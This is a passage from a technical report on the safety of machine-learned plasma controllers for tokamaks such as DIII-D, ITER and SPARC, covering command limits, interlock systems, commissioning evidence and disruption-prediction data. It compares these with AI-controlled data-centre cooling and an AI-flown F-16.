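PACMAN's rule could lead to either of the first two responses, because the paper does not specify what the lower levels do when they receive no request. Holding the last value is safe here if the controller misses one 50-millisecond cycle, but not if it misses two.

Switching off the heating can be risky, because a plasma that suddenly drops out of its high-confinement regime can move into the wall. In *Advanced Control in DIII-D*, Pajares, Wehner and colleagues simulated such a drop in a plasma that was supposed to stay about 2 cm from the inner wall. It briefly touched the wall after about 20 milliseconds.

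A conventional controller can keep the discharge going if it uses a different measurement, such as the stored energy estimated from magnetic signals. But the hand-over is itself a risk. On HL-3, plasmas disrupted after the conventional controller took over again.

PACMAN's developers suggest adding ramp-down sequences as a default response. A ramp-down has to lower the plasma current as well as the heating, and *Learning Plasma Dynamics and Robust Rampdown Trajectories with Predict-First Experiments at TCV* (2025) warns that this typically moves the plasma closer to several kinds of instability. The energy limit also falls with the current, so the heating has to come down fast enough to keep the plasma's energy below it. *Active Disruption Avoidance and Trajectory Design for Tokamak Ramp-downs* (2024) proposes using a learned policy to generate a library of ramp-down trajectories in advance,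 which engineers can check offline. In an emergency, the control system would then follow a checked trajectory instead of relying on a network's decisions.

In the example, the best plan is to hold the power for one cycle, then hand over to the conventional controller, and ramp down only if that controller also lacks a reliable measurement.

Withholding conflicting commands can cause the same problem. Suppose the beams deliver 10 megawatts, and one controller requests 7 while another requests 6. Both requests would reduce the power, but if PACMAN treats them as conflicting, it withholds both. Its developers suggest that one controller could instead set a base level and another add a small correction.

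On DIII-D, Pajares and colleagues tested a more flexible solution, an actuator manager that divides the available heating among several controllers by priority. In one discharge, they imitated the failure of an off-centre beam for 0.75 seconds. The manager raised the microwave power to compensate, but the microwaves reached their maximum and the stored energy only partly recovered. Earlier in the discharge, the manager had replaced some beam power with microwaves, and control of the safety factor at the plasma's centre had worsened. The team attributes this to the manager's model, which seems to have overestimated how much the microwaves could raise the safety factor.

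### What fixed limits cannot catch

PACMAN's final limits guarantee only that every command stays within its permitted range, which is weaker than its developers' claim that no bad command will be executed. In the stored-energy example, 12 megawatts was a permitted power, but holding it for 69 milliseconds took the plasma past its stability limit.

A fixed maximum low enough to be safe for every plasma would prevent this, but it could also rule out the plasmas that experimenters want. With τ at 0.1 seconds, a maximum of 11 megawatts keeps the energy at or below 1.1 megajoules. If the plasma starts to hold its heat for 0.13 seconds, the same power would raise the energy to 1.43 megajoules. A maximum of about 8.5 megawatts would be safe in both cases, but the plasma could not then reach the 1.0-megajoule target under the original conditions.

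Separate limits also allow dangerous combinations. Suppose a plasma is at 70% of the Greenwald density limit, and a policy raises the density by 20% while lowering the current by 20%. Each change may be within its own limit, but together they take the plasma to 105% of the density limit. Limiting the speed of changes, as PACMAN can do for beam power, gives other systems more time to react but does not stop a policy from slowly moving the plasma into a dangerous state.

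A limit can block the action the plasma needs, as the minimum beam power did in DIII-D discharge 193277. Policies should therefore be trained with the same limits they will have on the machine.

Some conventional controllers are designed to account for actuator limits. *Burn and density control in uncertain tokamak models with prescribed error bounds* (2026) describes one that keeps a burning plasma's energy and density within set bands. When an actuator cannot deliver the commanded output, the controller adjusts its target by an amount that depends on the shortfall. The design keeps commands within limits on size, sign and speed, but its developers have demonstrated the controller only in models.

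### Limits that depend on the plasma's state

A control barrier function converts a limit on the plasma into a limit on the next command. Let h be the remaining safety margin, so that the plasma is safe as long as h is not negative. As *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) explains, a command is acceptable if

dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where α is a function that is zero when h is zero and rises with h. The margin may shrink quickly while it is large, but it has to stop shrinking before it becomes negative.

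In the stored-energy example, h = 1.1 − W. If α(h) = 20h, the condition becomes

P ≤ W/τ + 20(1.1 − W).

This rule allows 12 megawatts of heating when the stored energy is 1.0 megajoule. At 1.1 megajoules it allows only 11 megawatts, just enough to replace the heat the plasma loses. A filter could apply the rule to any policy's commands and change only those that exceed the limit.

The guarantee depends on the model behind the rule. If the filter assumes τ is 0.1 seconds when it is really 0.13, a policy that always requests the maximum would take the plasma to about 1.24 megajoules, 13% above the limit. A sensor that reads too low would also let the true energy exceed the limit. A filter is therefore vulnerable to distribution shift too, although engineers can inspect its short formula more easily than a neural network.

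Engineers can also calculate a reachable set, which contains every state the plasma could enter under the controller's commands and a given range of disturbances. If no state in the set crosses a limit, the controller is safe under those assumptions. For neural networks, the calculation usually overestimates the set, and the excess grows with the size of the network. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025), a robotics paper, reports that this limits the method to networks of hundreds of neurons. It therefore uses a large network to propose a path and a small, verified controller to follow it.

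Pajares and colleagues use a similar division for plasma shape. Their reference governor leaves the feedback controller unchanged but replaces any target that a model predicts would be unsafe. In a simulation of DIII-D, the operators' target for elongation rose from 1.75 to 1.85, but the governor capped it at about 1.8 to keep the vertical instability from growing faster than the team's limit. In the simulation where the plasma touched the inner wall without the governor, the governor prevented the contact by temporarily moving the target away from the wall. A governor could in principle supervise a learned controller in the same way, but it would need a model of how the plasma responds under that controller.

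Other fusion work on formal safety has not been run on the machines either. *A Formally Verified Plasma Vertical Position Control Algorithm* (Wu, Rosenberg and Fulton, 2020) combined formal verification with numerical simulation to analyse an algorithm that stabilises the plasma vertically. *Evaluation and Verification of Physics-Informed Neural Models of the Grad-Shafranov Equation* (2025) tried a network-verification tool on neural networks that calculate the plasma's equilibrium. A controller might use these networks, but they do not issue commands themselves.

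The learned controller in *From Uncertain to Safe* (2025) kept the safety factor above a set bound in all its tests in a simulated tokamak. It relies on conformal prediction, whose guarantee often fails under feedback control because the controller's commands change the data.

### Protection outside the control system

None of these methods helps if the control computer fails, so large tokamaks also have separate protection systems. ITER will have three layers. The plasma control system runs the discharge, the interlock system protects the machine, and the central safety system protects people and handles nuclear safety.

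ITER's interlock system uses different hardware for different response times. *Advancing the ITER interlock system* (Brans, 2020) describes industrial controllers for events that allow between 100 milliseconds and 1 second. These controllers work in pairs so that one can take over from the other, and a controller that fails goes into a known safe state. Programmable chips handle faster events. For the most urgent magnet faults, wires connect the sensors to the actuators with no central computer in between.

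The fastest way to end an ITER discharge is to drain the magnets' energy through resistors and shut down the plasma with the mitigation system. This puts large forces and heat loads on the machine, so the interlock system should do it only when necessary. *Configurable real-time emergency pulse termination system for investment protection* (Karkinsky, Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that first gives the plasma control system time to end the discharge gently.

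Their system assigns deadlines to 42 types of stop request, and 32 counters track the time left before each protective action. Suppose a fault requires the heating to be off within 60 seconds. After 20 seconds, the counter shows 40. If a second fault then sets a 10-second deadline for the same action, the counter drops to 10, while a 90-second deadline would leave it at 40. When a counter reaches zero, the interlock system acts, whatever the plasma control system is doing. The requests stay in force until the discharge ends, so a controller cannot cancel them. The team has validated a prototype on a test platform, and ITER will need the system when integrated commissioning begins.

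This arrangement avoids the main weakness of PACMAN's rule because a separate system eventually acts if the controller does nothing. The interlock system also monitors a regular "heartbeat" signal from the plasma control system, but this shows only that the software is running. A learned policy that sends harmful commands on schedule would not interrupt the heartbeat, so the interlock system would have to detect their effects on the machine or plasma.

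The disruption mitigation system divides responsibility similarly. *The ITER disruption mitigation trigger*, by Pautasso, de Vries and colleagues, describes a preliminary design in which the plasma control system decides which injectors to use and when, and regularly sends this plan to the central interlock system. Either system can decide to trigger mitigation, but only the interlock system can fire the injectors. The interlock system also starts a mitigated shutdown if the plasma current exceeds a set value, and takes over with the latest valid plan if the plasma control system fails. If too few injectors are ready, the plasma control system should ramp the plasma down as a precaution.

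Protection software can have faults too. ITER's operators sometimes need to disable an interlock during maintenance, which they do by exchanging three messages with the system in a fixed order. In *Applying Model Checking to Critical PLC Applications*, Fernández, Darvas and colleagues examined the program that handles these messages using model checking, which searches a model of the program for any sequence of inputs that breaks a requirement. They found sequences in which the program could disable a protection even though some messages had arrived out of order, and others in which it could ignore a request to abort. When they published, the developers still had to determine whether these were real faults or the result of imprecise requirements or analysis. Earlier checks had already led to corrections.

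The program had only about 1,500 lines and 150 variables, but the team still had to simplify it for some checks. Karkinsky and colleagues use the same message protocol to load the deadlines into their termination system, so a protocol error could affect more than maintenance.

### Which layers can contain learned programs?

ITER's engineers can use machine learning more freely in systems that advise or control than in those that provide the last line of protection. The table summarises the published designs.

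| Part of ITER | What it can do | Learned programs |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring software | Warn operators about unusual behaviour | In development |
| Plasma control system | Command actuators and request mitigation | Possible, including disruption predictors |
| Interlock system | Override the control system and fire the injectors | None described |
| Central safety system | Protect people and nuclear safety | None described |

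*Design and Implementation of Machine Learning-Based Anomaly Detection* (Paret, 2025) describes several learned algorithms in the monitoring software that look for unexpected behaviour in the machine's measurements during and between discharges. Their errors can mislead an operator but do not directly move an actuator.

A learned predictor in the plasma control system could have much larger effects, because that system can send the interlock system a request to fire the injectors. Pautasso and colleagues note that trained predictors age and extrapolate poorly. Their design also allows other evidence, such as loss of vertical control or a plant fault, to trigger mitigation.

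Learned controllers must also meet ITER's requirements for control algorithms. *Burn and density control in uncertain tokamak models with prescribed error bounds* explains that ITER must achieve good control within about 1,200 commissioning discharges, which leaves little time for tuning on the machine. ITER therefore requires all its control algorithms to be based on models suitable for control design. A policy trained in a simulator might satisfy this requirement, but one that needs many trial discharges on ITER would not.

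ITER requires its interlock system to comply with IEC 61508, an international standard for the safety of electronic systems (García Siguero, 2022, *Verification and Validation of ITER Interlock System Fast Architecture*). The standard recommends formal methods for critical software. Formal methods are already difficult to apply to a 1,500-line program, and the current ones for neural networks work only on small networks. A learned interlock would therefore be hard to justify even if it performed well in tests.

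People still choose the limits and deadlines that the automatic systems enforce. PACMAN's users set minimum and maximum values, according to Nuclear News. Karkinsky and colleagues plan to define procedures for setting ITER's deadlines from hazard analyses. Brans reports that ITER's operators will also be able to override the central interlock system's decisions, so protection partly depends on when they are allowed to.

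### Commissioning a learned controller

Before a learned program controls a plasma, engineers can test it in stages. They can start with replay, feeding it recorded measurements and checking its outputs. This can reveal wrong units, missing signals or calculations that take too long. In *ITER RTF Disruption Predictor*, Arranz used JET's disruption predictor, APODIS, to test the speed of ITER's real-time software. Over four hours, a prediction took about 40 microseconds on average and 92 at most, well within the target of 1 millisecond. This shows that the software is fast enough to run such a predictor, but it doesn't show whether APODIS would predict ITER's disruptions.

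Replay cannot show how the plasma would respond to a controller's commands, so the next stage is a simulation that includes the rest of the control system. ITER's simulator, described by Humphreys and colleagues, has a module for the central interlock system and a tool that inserts events into a simulated discharge. Engineers can check, for instance, what happens when a heating system fails while the plasma is close to a limit. PACMAN has a simpler tool, which replaces a model's prediction with values chosen by the user. Engineers can enter a high risk and test whether it triggers the right response, without waiting for the plasma to become unstable.

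The program can then run silently on the machine, as APODIS did on JET, before it acts on the plasma.

Operators usually keep a learned controller's first trials on the plasma short, such as 100 to 400 milliseconds on HL-3. This limits the damage from a slow failure but provides little evidence about long discharges. If failures occur at a constant average rate and none occurs in T seconds of control, engineers can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/T per second. For HL-3's three successful discharges in the second campaign, which total 0.76 seconds, that limit is almost four failures per second. To show that a controller fails less than once per 400 seconds, the length of a typical ITER burn, engineers would need about 1,200 seconds without a failure. Many short trials could add up to that total but would still miss problems that take longer to develop.

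Retraining weakens this evidence because the new policy may behave differently from the one that passed the tests. PACMAN makes retraining easier. Rothstein told gHale that the first model took months to install and the second only a couple of days, and that a team could try a retrained model every week. Engineers would need to repeat the replay and simulation tests at the same pace.

Operators can also abort a discharge, but often not in time. Rothstein estimates that a focused operator responds within seconds, while PACMAN typically completes a cycle in about 20 milliseconds. In the stored-energy example, the plasma passed its limit after 69 milliseconds, too soon for an operator to respond. An operator can stop a slow drift or cancel the next discharge, but automatic systems have to handle anything faster.

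## Do the conditions that made these trials safe hold on ITER, SPARC and other machines?

Discharge 193277 on DIII-D ended in a disruption under a learned controller, and three discharges later Seo and colleagues were running the controller again with a different threshold. They could do so because the conditions of the trial kept the consequences of failure small. Only some of these conditions will hold on ITER and SPARC.

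### What made failures cheap

Trials of learned magnetic control have lasted 3 seconds at most, which gives rare failures few chances to occur. If a controller has a 1% chance of failing in any 3 seconds, it has a 63% chance of failing within 300 seconds and will almost certainly fail within 3,000.

People also study the data after each discharge and can change the program before the next one. Rea describes a project on TCV that used a learned model to plan ramp-downs. As the team updated the model and the plans with new data, the ramp-downs became faster and stopped ending in disruptions.

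Present machines usually survive their disruptions. HL-3's team, for example, could run the same policy again after a campaign in which many plasmas disrupted.

A tested conventional controller was another safeguard. It formed the plasma before each hand-over, and in one of the EXL-50U trials it controlled the fast vertical coils throughout.

Engineers could also check their simulators against a working machine. The TCV team, for instance, based its randomised training on TCV's own records.

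### Where ITER and SPARC stand

Neither ITER nor SPARC has produced a plasma yet. ITER (2026) announced in July that faster assembly had moved installation of the last core segment from December 2027 to mid-2027. Voltgrid News reported that after the seventh segment went in, ITER's assembly manager told reporters to expect the last by early spring. Crews must then align and weld the nine segments into one sealed chamber. Research operation should start in 2034, and ITER (2024) plans 27 months of research before the next round of assembly.

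SPARC should start about seven years earlier than ITER. In August 2026, Bob Mumgaard, chief executive of Commonwealth Fusion Systems, called it "about 80% complete" (Trabish, 2026, *Commonwealth Fusion Systems aims to complete demonstration reactor with $1B funding round*). The target date is now 2027, little changed from the late 2026 or early 2027 given in Axios' *Google DeepMind partners with fusion startup* (2025). According to Shankland, SPARC will begin with a simple first plasma and move gradually to more powerful discharges.

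### Energy, time and repair

For machines with similar proportions, the energy in a plasma's magnetic field is roughly proportional to RI², where R is the major radius and I is the plasma current. Wall area is roughly proportional to R², so the magnetic energy per unit of wall area is roughly proportional to I²/R. The table compares ITER and SPARC with TCV at 150,000 amperes, the current used in its basic learned-control test. *Overview of the SPARC tokamak* (Creely et al., 2020) gives the 10 seconds for SPARC.

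| | TCV, learned control | SPARC, design | ITER, design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plasma current | 0.15 million A | 8.7 million A | 15 million A |
| Magnetic energy, relative to TCV | 1 | about 7,000 | about 70,000 |
| Magnetic energy per area of wall, relative to TCV | 1 | about 1,600 | about 1,400 |
| Duration | up to 1 s of learned control | 10 s at full current | 300–500 s of burn, later up to 3,000 s |
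| Records from the machine itself at first plasma | none needed: in use since 1992 | none | none |

SPARC will hold about a tenth of ITER's magnetic energy, but its wall is much smaller, so the load per unit of area is slightly higher than ITER's. The estimate ignores the plasma's heat, how unevenly it reaches the wall, and the effect of mitigation. Even so, the difference from TCV is a factor of more than a thousand, so we can infer almost nothing about SPARC or ITER from harmless disruptions on TCV.

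ITER's temporary, uncooled wall will restore part of the old tolerance for disruptions during the first research phase, which lasts 27 months. Yoon, Deshpande and colleagues (2025), in *The 2024 New Baseline ITER Research Plan*, accept that disruptions may damage the wall's surface, but because the wall is uncooled, this damage cannot cause a water leak inside the vessel. Mistakes with a learned controller on ITER would therefore do the least harm during this phase.

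ITER's pulses will be much longer than SPARC's. A controller with a 1% chance of failing every 3 seconds would fail in about 3% of SPARC's 10-second discharges, which might be tolerable at low current. The same controller would be useless for an ITER burn. However, long discharges give operators time to notice a slow drift and correct it before the end.

ITER and SPARC both run in pulses, so people can still review the data between pulses. A conventional controller will also be available, but on the first day it will be as untested on the machine as a learned one. ITER's engineers plan to commission the control, interlock and mitigation systems during the first research phase. Once the conventional system works, they could add learned control, but only for the kinds of plasma on which they have tested the conventional system.

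### A plasma that heats itself

ITER's and SPARC's plasmas will differ from all earlier tokamak plasmas in where their heat comes from. When deuterium and tritium fuse, a helium nucleus carries away about a fifth of the energy. It has an electric charge, so the magnetic field holds it and it heats the plasma. The neutron carries the other four fifths out. If Q is the fusion power divided by the external heating power, the plasma's own reactions supply a share

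f = (Q/5) / (1 + Q/5) = Q / (Q + 5)

of the heating. That is 17% at Q = 1 and 67% at Q = 10. Shankland notes that only the National Ignition Facility, a laser machine in California, has exceeded Q = 1, so in no tokamak has f reached 17%. SPARC's first goal is to pass that mark, and its design allows for Q above 10. ITER's goal is a Q of at least 10 with 500 megawatts of fusion power.

At Q = 10, ITER's actuators would supply 50 megawatts of heating and the helium nuclei would supply 100 megawatts. Cutting the external power by 10% would therefore reduce the total heating by only 3.3%, compared with 10% in a plasma heated only externally. Feedback can cope with a weaker actuator, as in the earlier example of a displaced plasma.

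The feedback from self-heating is harder to prepare for. If the plasma becomes 5% hotter at the same density, fusion power at ITER's temperatures rises by roughly 10%, which adds 10 megawatts of self-heating. A controller would have to cut the external heating by a fifth to cancel it. A hotter plasma also loses heat faster, which helps the controller, but nobody has measured the balance between the two effects in a tokamak at such a high Q. The same readings and command will lead to a different next state than in existing tokamaks, which is a change in p(y | x). Engineers can simulate self-heating and vary its strength in training, but they have no comparable tokamak discharge to check the range against.

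### The disruptions a predictor would need

Shen and colleagues describe an "inherent contradiction" in disruption prediction for future tokamaks. Predictors are trained on data from disruptions, but the machines that most need a predictor are also the least able to tolerate disruptions.

ITER's limits on neutrons suggest how few disruptions may be available to train a predictor. Yoon and colleagues plan for 3.5 × 10²⁵ neutrons in the first deuterium-tritium phase. Each reaction yields one neutron and 2.8 × 10⁻¹² joules, so 500 megawatts of fusion power produces about 1.8 × 10²⁰ neutrons a second. The allowance would cover about 660 burns of 300 seconds at full power, or about 4,000 burns of 50 seconds. If 1% of these discharges disrupted, ITER would collect between 7 and 40 full-power disruptions over the phase's five two-year cycles. When Dormido-Canto and colleagues trained predictors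 from scratch on JET, the results became steady only after 42 disruptions.

ITER can collect disruption data with less risk of damage at low current, but those plasmas differ from the ones a predictor will eventually have to handle. In the first research phase, Yoon and colleagues plan to reach full current only in L-mode, the ordinary confinement regime, and to explore H-mode, the high-confinement regime that ITER needs for its fusion goals, at no more than 7.5 million amperes and half the full magnetic field. A predictor trained on data from this phase would have examples of full-current plasmas and of H-mode plasmas, but none of H-mode at full current.

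Before the deuterium-tritium phase, ITER will also get its cooled wall, 33 megawatts of beam heating and new instruments. Its operators then plan to develop each kind of plasma in deuterium before repeating it with tritium, which reduces the number of neutrons produced. The deuterium plasmas give a predictor a useful intermediate step, but they will have very little self-heating.

SPARC's operators have a similar choice. Shankland describes two routes to Q > 1, one at the full magnetic field of 12.2 tesla in L-mode and the other at a lower field in H-mode. A predictor trained on data from one route would have little training data from the other.

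### Borrowing high-power data from older machines

Researchers at MIT and their partners have tested a way to handle this gap. In *Scenario adaptive disruption prediction study for next generation burning-plasma tokamaks*, Zhu, Rea and colleagues (2021) compared low-performance and high-performance discharges on several existing tokamaks. They used a machine's high-performance discharges to stand in for the future conditions a predictor will face. A talk by Rea (2023) showed one set of training data that combined low-performance discharges from DIII-D with high-performance ones from EAST.

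Predictors trained on many low-performance discharges worked poorly on high-performance discharges from the same tokamak. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the signals being closely correlated and following different distributions in the two regimes. Without high-performance data from the target machine, predictors did best when trained on its low-performance data and high-performance data from other machines.

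This strategy is reasonable for SPARC and ITER because both will produce low-power discharges first and can use the archives of older tokamaks. It is also consistent with the tests on HL-3, in which an ordinary network lost accuracy quickly as the current rose beyond its training range. But the strategy was best only compared with the other mixtures of training data, and the study does not show that it reaches the detection rates of at least 95% that ITER needs.

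The plan also assumes that the network's inputs describe the physics in a form that applies to both the new machine and the old ones. Without such inputs, the network cannot separate the effects of the machine from those of the level of performance, because the training set contains the new machine at low performance and the old ones at high performance. The data cannot fully test this assumption, since any difference between the two groups could come from either cause. The study also found that accuracy across machines improved strongly when the tokamaks ran with matching operational parameters, which supports this reading. Zhu and colleagues single out dimensionless quantities, such as the safety factor near the edge and the plasma's pressure relative to the short-way magnetic field.

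They therefore recommend running the discharges planned for future tokamaks on existing ones, to record relevant disruptions where they do little harm. DIII-D can imitate ITER's safety factor and low torque, as it did in Seo and colleagues' experiment, but not a plasma that supplies two thirds of its own heat. Wall material can also differ. Rea names tungsten as the biggest limitation of the TCV ramp-down work, because TCV has carbon walls and tungsten makes ramp-downs much harder on high-performance machines.

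### What SPARC's partners have built and what they plan

Commonwealth Fusion Systems, SPARC's owner, is trying to learn as much as possible in simulation before the first plasma. Its partnership with Google DeepMind, announced in October 2025, centres on TORAX, an open-source simulator of how heat, electric current and matter move through the core of a plasma. The company is also working with NVIDIA and Siemens to build a "digital twin", a detailed computer model of the machine that engineers can compare with the real one. The table separates what exists from what the companies plan.

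| Work | Status in the companies' announcements |
|---|---|
| TORAX | Released in 2024; in daily use at Commonwealth Fusion Systems |
| Automated search for the best discharge settings | Infrastructure under development; simulated examples |
| Reinforcement learning to spread exhaust heat over the wall | Under investigation |
| A learned component in SPARC's control system | A possibility |
| Digital twin with NVIDIA and Siemens | Under development since its announcement in January 2026 |

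The search for good settings happens before a discharge. In *Bringing AI to the next generation of fusion energy* (2025), Google DeepMind expects TORAX to run "millions of virtual experiments" before SPARC starts. Engineers can inspect the resulting plan, test it in another simulator and reject it, so the search carries less risk than live control. The search can still exploit errors in TORAX, as an optimiser exploits errors in a learned predictor, and every run shares those errors. The team planned to calibrate TORAX against records from past tokamaks and more detailed simulations. It also proposed looking for settings that are robust as well as powerful, which should help if the real plasma differs slightly from the simulated one.

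Live control is the more ambitious part. At full power, SPARC's exhaust heat will fall on a small area, and one way to protect the wall is to sweep the heat back and forth with the magnets. Google DeepMind was investigating whether a reinforcement-learning policy could learn to do this. A policy that swept too slowly could overheat the wall without causing a disruption that would warn the operators. A more cautious use, suggested on the same page, is to have reinforcement learning quickly tune a conventional controller for a particular discharge, so that the live controller is one engineers already know how to analyse.

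Commonwealth Fusion Systems' *Google DeepMind and CFS take fusion to the next level* compares advance planning to plotting a flight and live control to flying the plane. It says that AI "could be used as a component within the control system", but it doesn't describe a tested controller for SPARC. The evidence it cites is the work on TCV, whose plasmas hold far less energy than SPARC's would.

SPARC's digital twin is meant for more than plasma control. Commonwealth Fusion Systems wants to run simulations and "quickly compare the experimental results from the machine to the simulations", according to Nuclear News' *CFS working with NVIDIA, Siemens on SPARC digital twin* (2026). The company's *How NVIDIA AI and simulation libraries and Siemens tools can accelerate fusion* gives the example of checking that neighbouring parts still have enough clearance when the magnets move. Enlit World's *Commonwealth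 Fusion Systems partners on SPARC digital twin* quotes a prediction that the twin will compress years of experiments into weeks. This prediction can't be tested until SPARC runs, because only measurements from the machine can show where the twin is wrong. A quick comparison after each discharge would still strengthen human review of the data, which was one of the conditions that made earlier trials safe.

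### Cooling a data centre

In Google's data centres, by comparison, almost all the conditions are favourable. Their cooling plants have pumps, chillers and cooling towers that affect one another, and the best settings change with the weather and server load. From 2016, a learned system recommended settings and human operators decided whether to apply them. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the next version, which controlled the plants directly.

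Every five minutes, neural networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use, and the system picks the most efficient one that meets its safety constraints. It discards actions whose predicted effects are too uncertain. The local control system checks the chosen action against its own limits before carrying it out. If something goes wrong or an operator steps in, the plant returns to its conventional rules.

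The shift here was mainly seasonal, though the system's own decisions also caused gradual change. Operators saw the system learn to take advantage of winter weather by producing colder water than usual. Energy savings grew from about 12% to about 30% over nine months as data accumulated. The team kept the system within a narrow operating range, giving up some savings for reliability.

Moving to other buildings was a larger shift. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports live trials at two commercial sites, with energy savings of about 9% and 13%. Two of the main difficulties it describes, learning from limited records and satisfying the constraints, also arise in fusion.

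Data center cooling controllers, like fusion controllers, have layered limits and a conventional fallback, but they have far more time to respond. A single five-minute decision interval in cooling is as long as an entire 300-second burn on ITER. A server room warms up over minutes, so doing nothing for one cycle is usually safe, whereas the plasma in the earlier stored-energy example passed its limit after 69 milliseconds. Engineers can also let a cooling controller learn on the real plant. *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (Lazic et al., 2018) describes a system that regulated a server floor safely after a few hours of cautious exploration. A controller cannot explore this way on ITER or SPARC at full power.

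### Flying a fighter aircraft

Aircraft are closer to tokamaks, because a wrong command can destroy the machine within seconds. In the Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency, developers trained AI agents in simulation and first used them to fly the X-62A, a modified F-16 fighter, in December 2022. *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports no major problems but some differences from the simulated results.

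By September 2023, a learned pilot was flying practice dogfights against a human pilot in an F-16. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) reports the team made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 test flights. Safety pilots on board could switch the learned pilot off, but never needed to during the dogfights. In May 2024, Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall flew in the aircraft while the AI controlled it.

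These trials resemble the ones on TCV and DIII-D in that the developers trained the software in a simulator, flew it for a limited time, studied the recordings and changed it before the next flight. Twenty-one flights without an emergency are weak evidence of reliability. Even if each flight had a 10% chance of an emergency, 21 in a row would pass without one about 11% of the time.

The X-62A had two advantages that a new tokamak lacks. Decades of F-16 flights had given engineers a well-tested model of how the aircraft responds, while nobody has comparable records for SPARC or ITER. The safety pilot could also make the aircraft safe by levelling off. A pilot 3,000 metres above the ground and descending at 200 metres a second has 15 seconds to do this, and can then take as long as necessary to decide what to do next. A tokamak plasma at full current has no equivalent of level flight, because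 even a controlled shutdown takes it closer to several instabilities. ITER will need many seconds to bring its current down, and its fallback controller has to keep working throughout.
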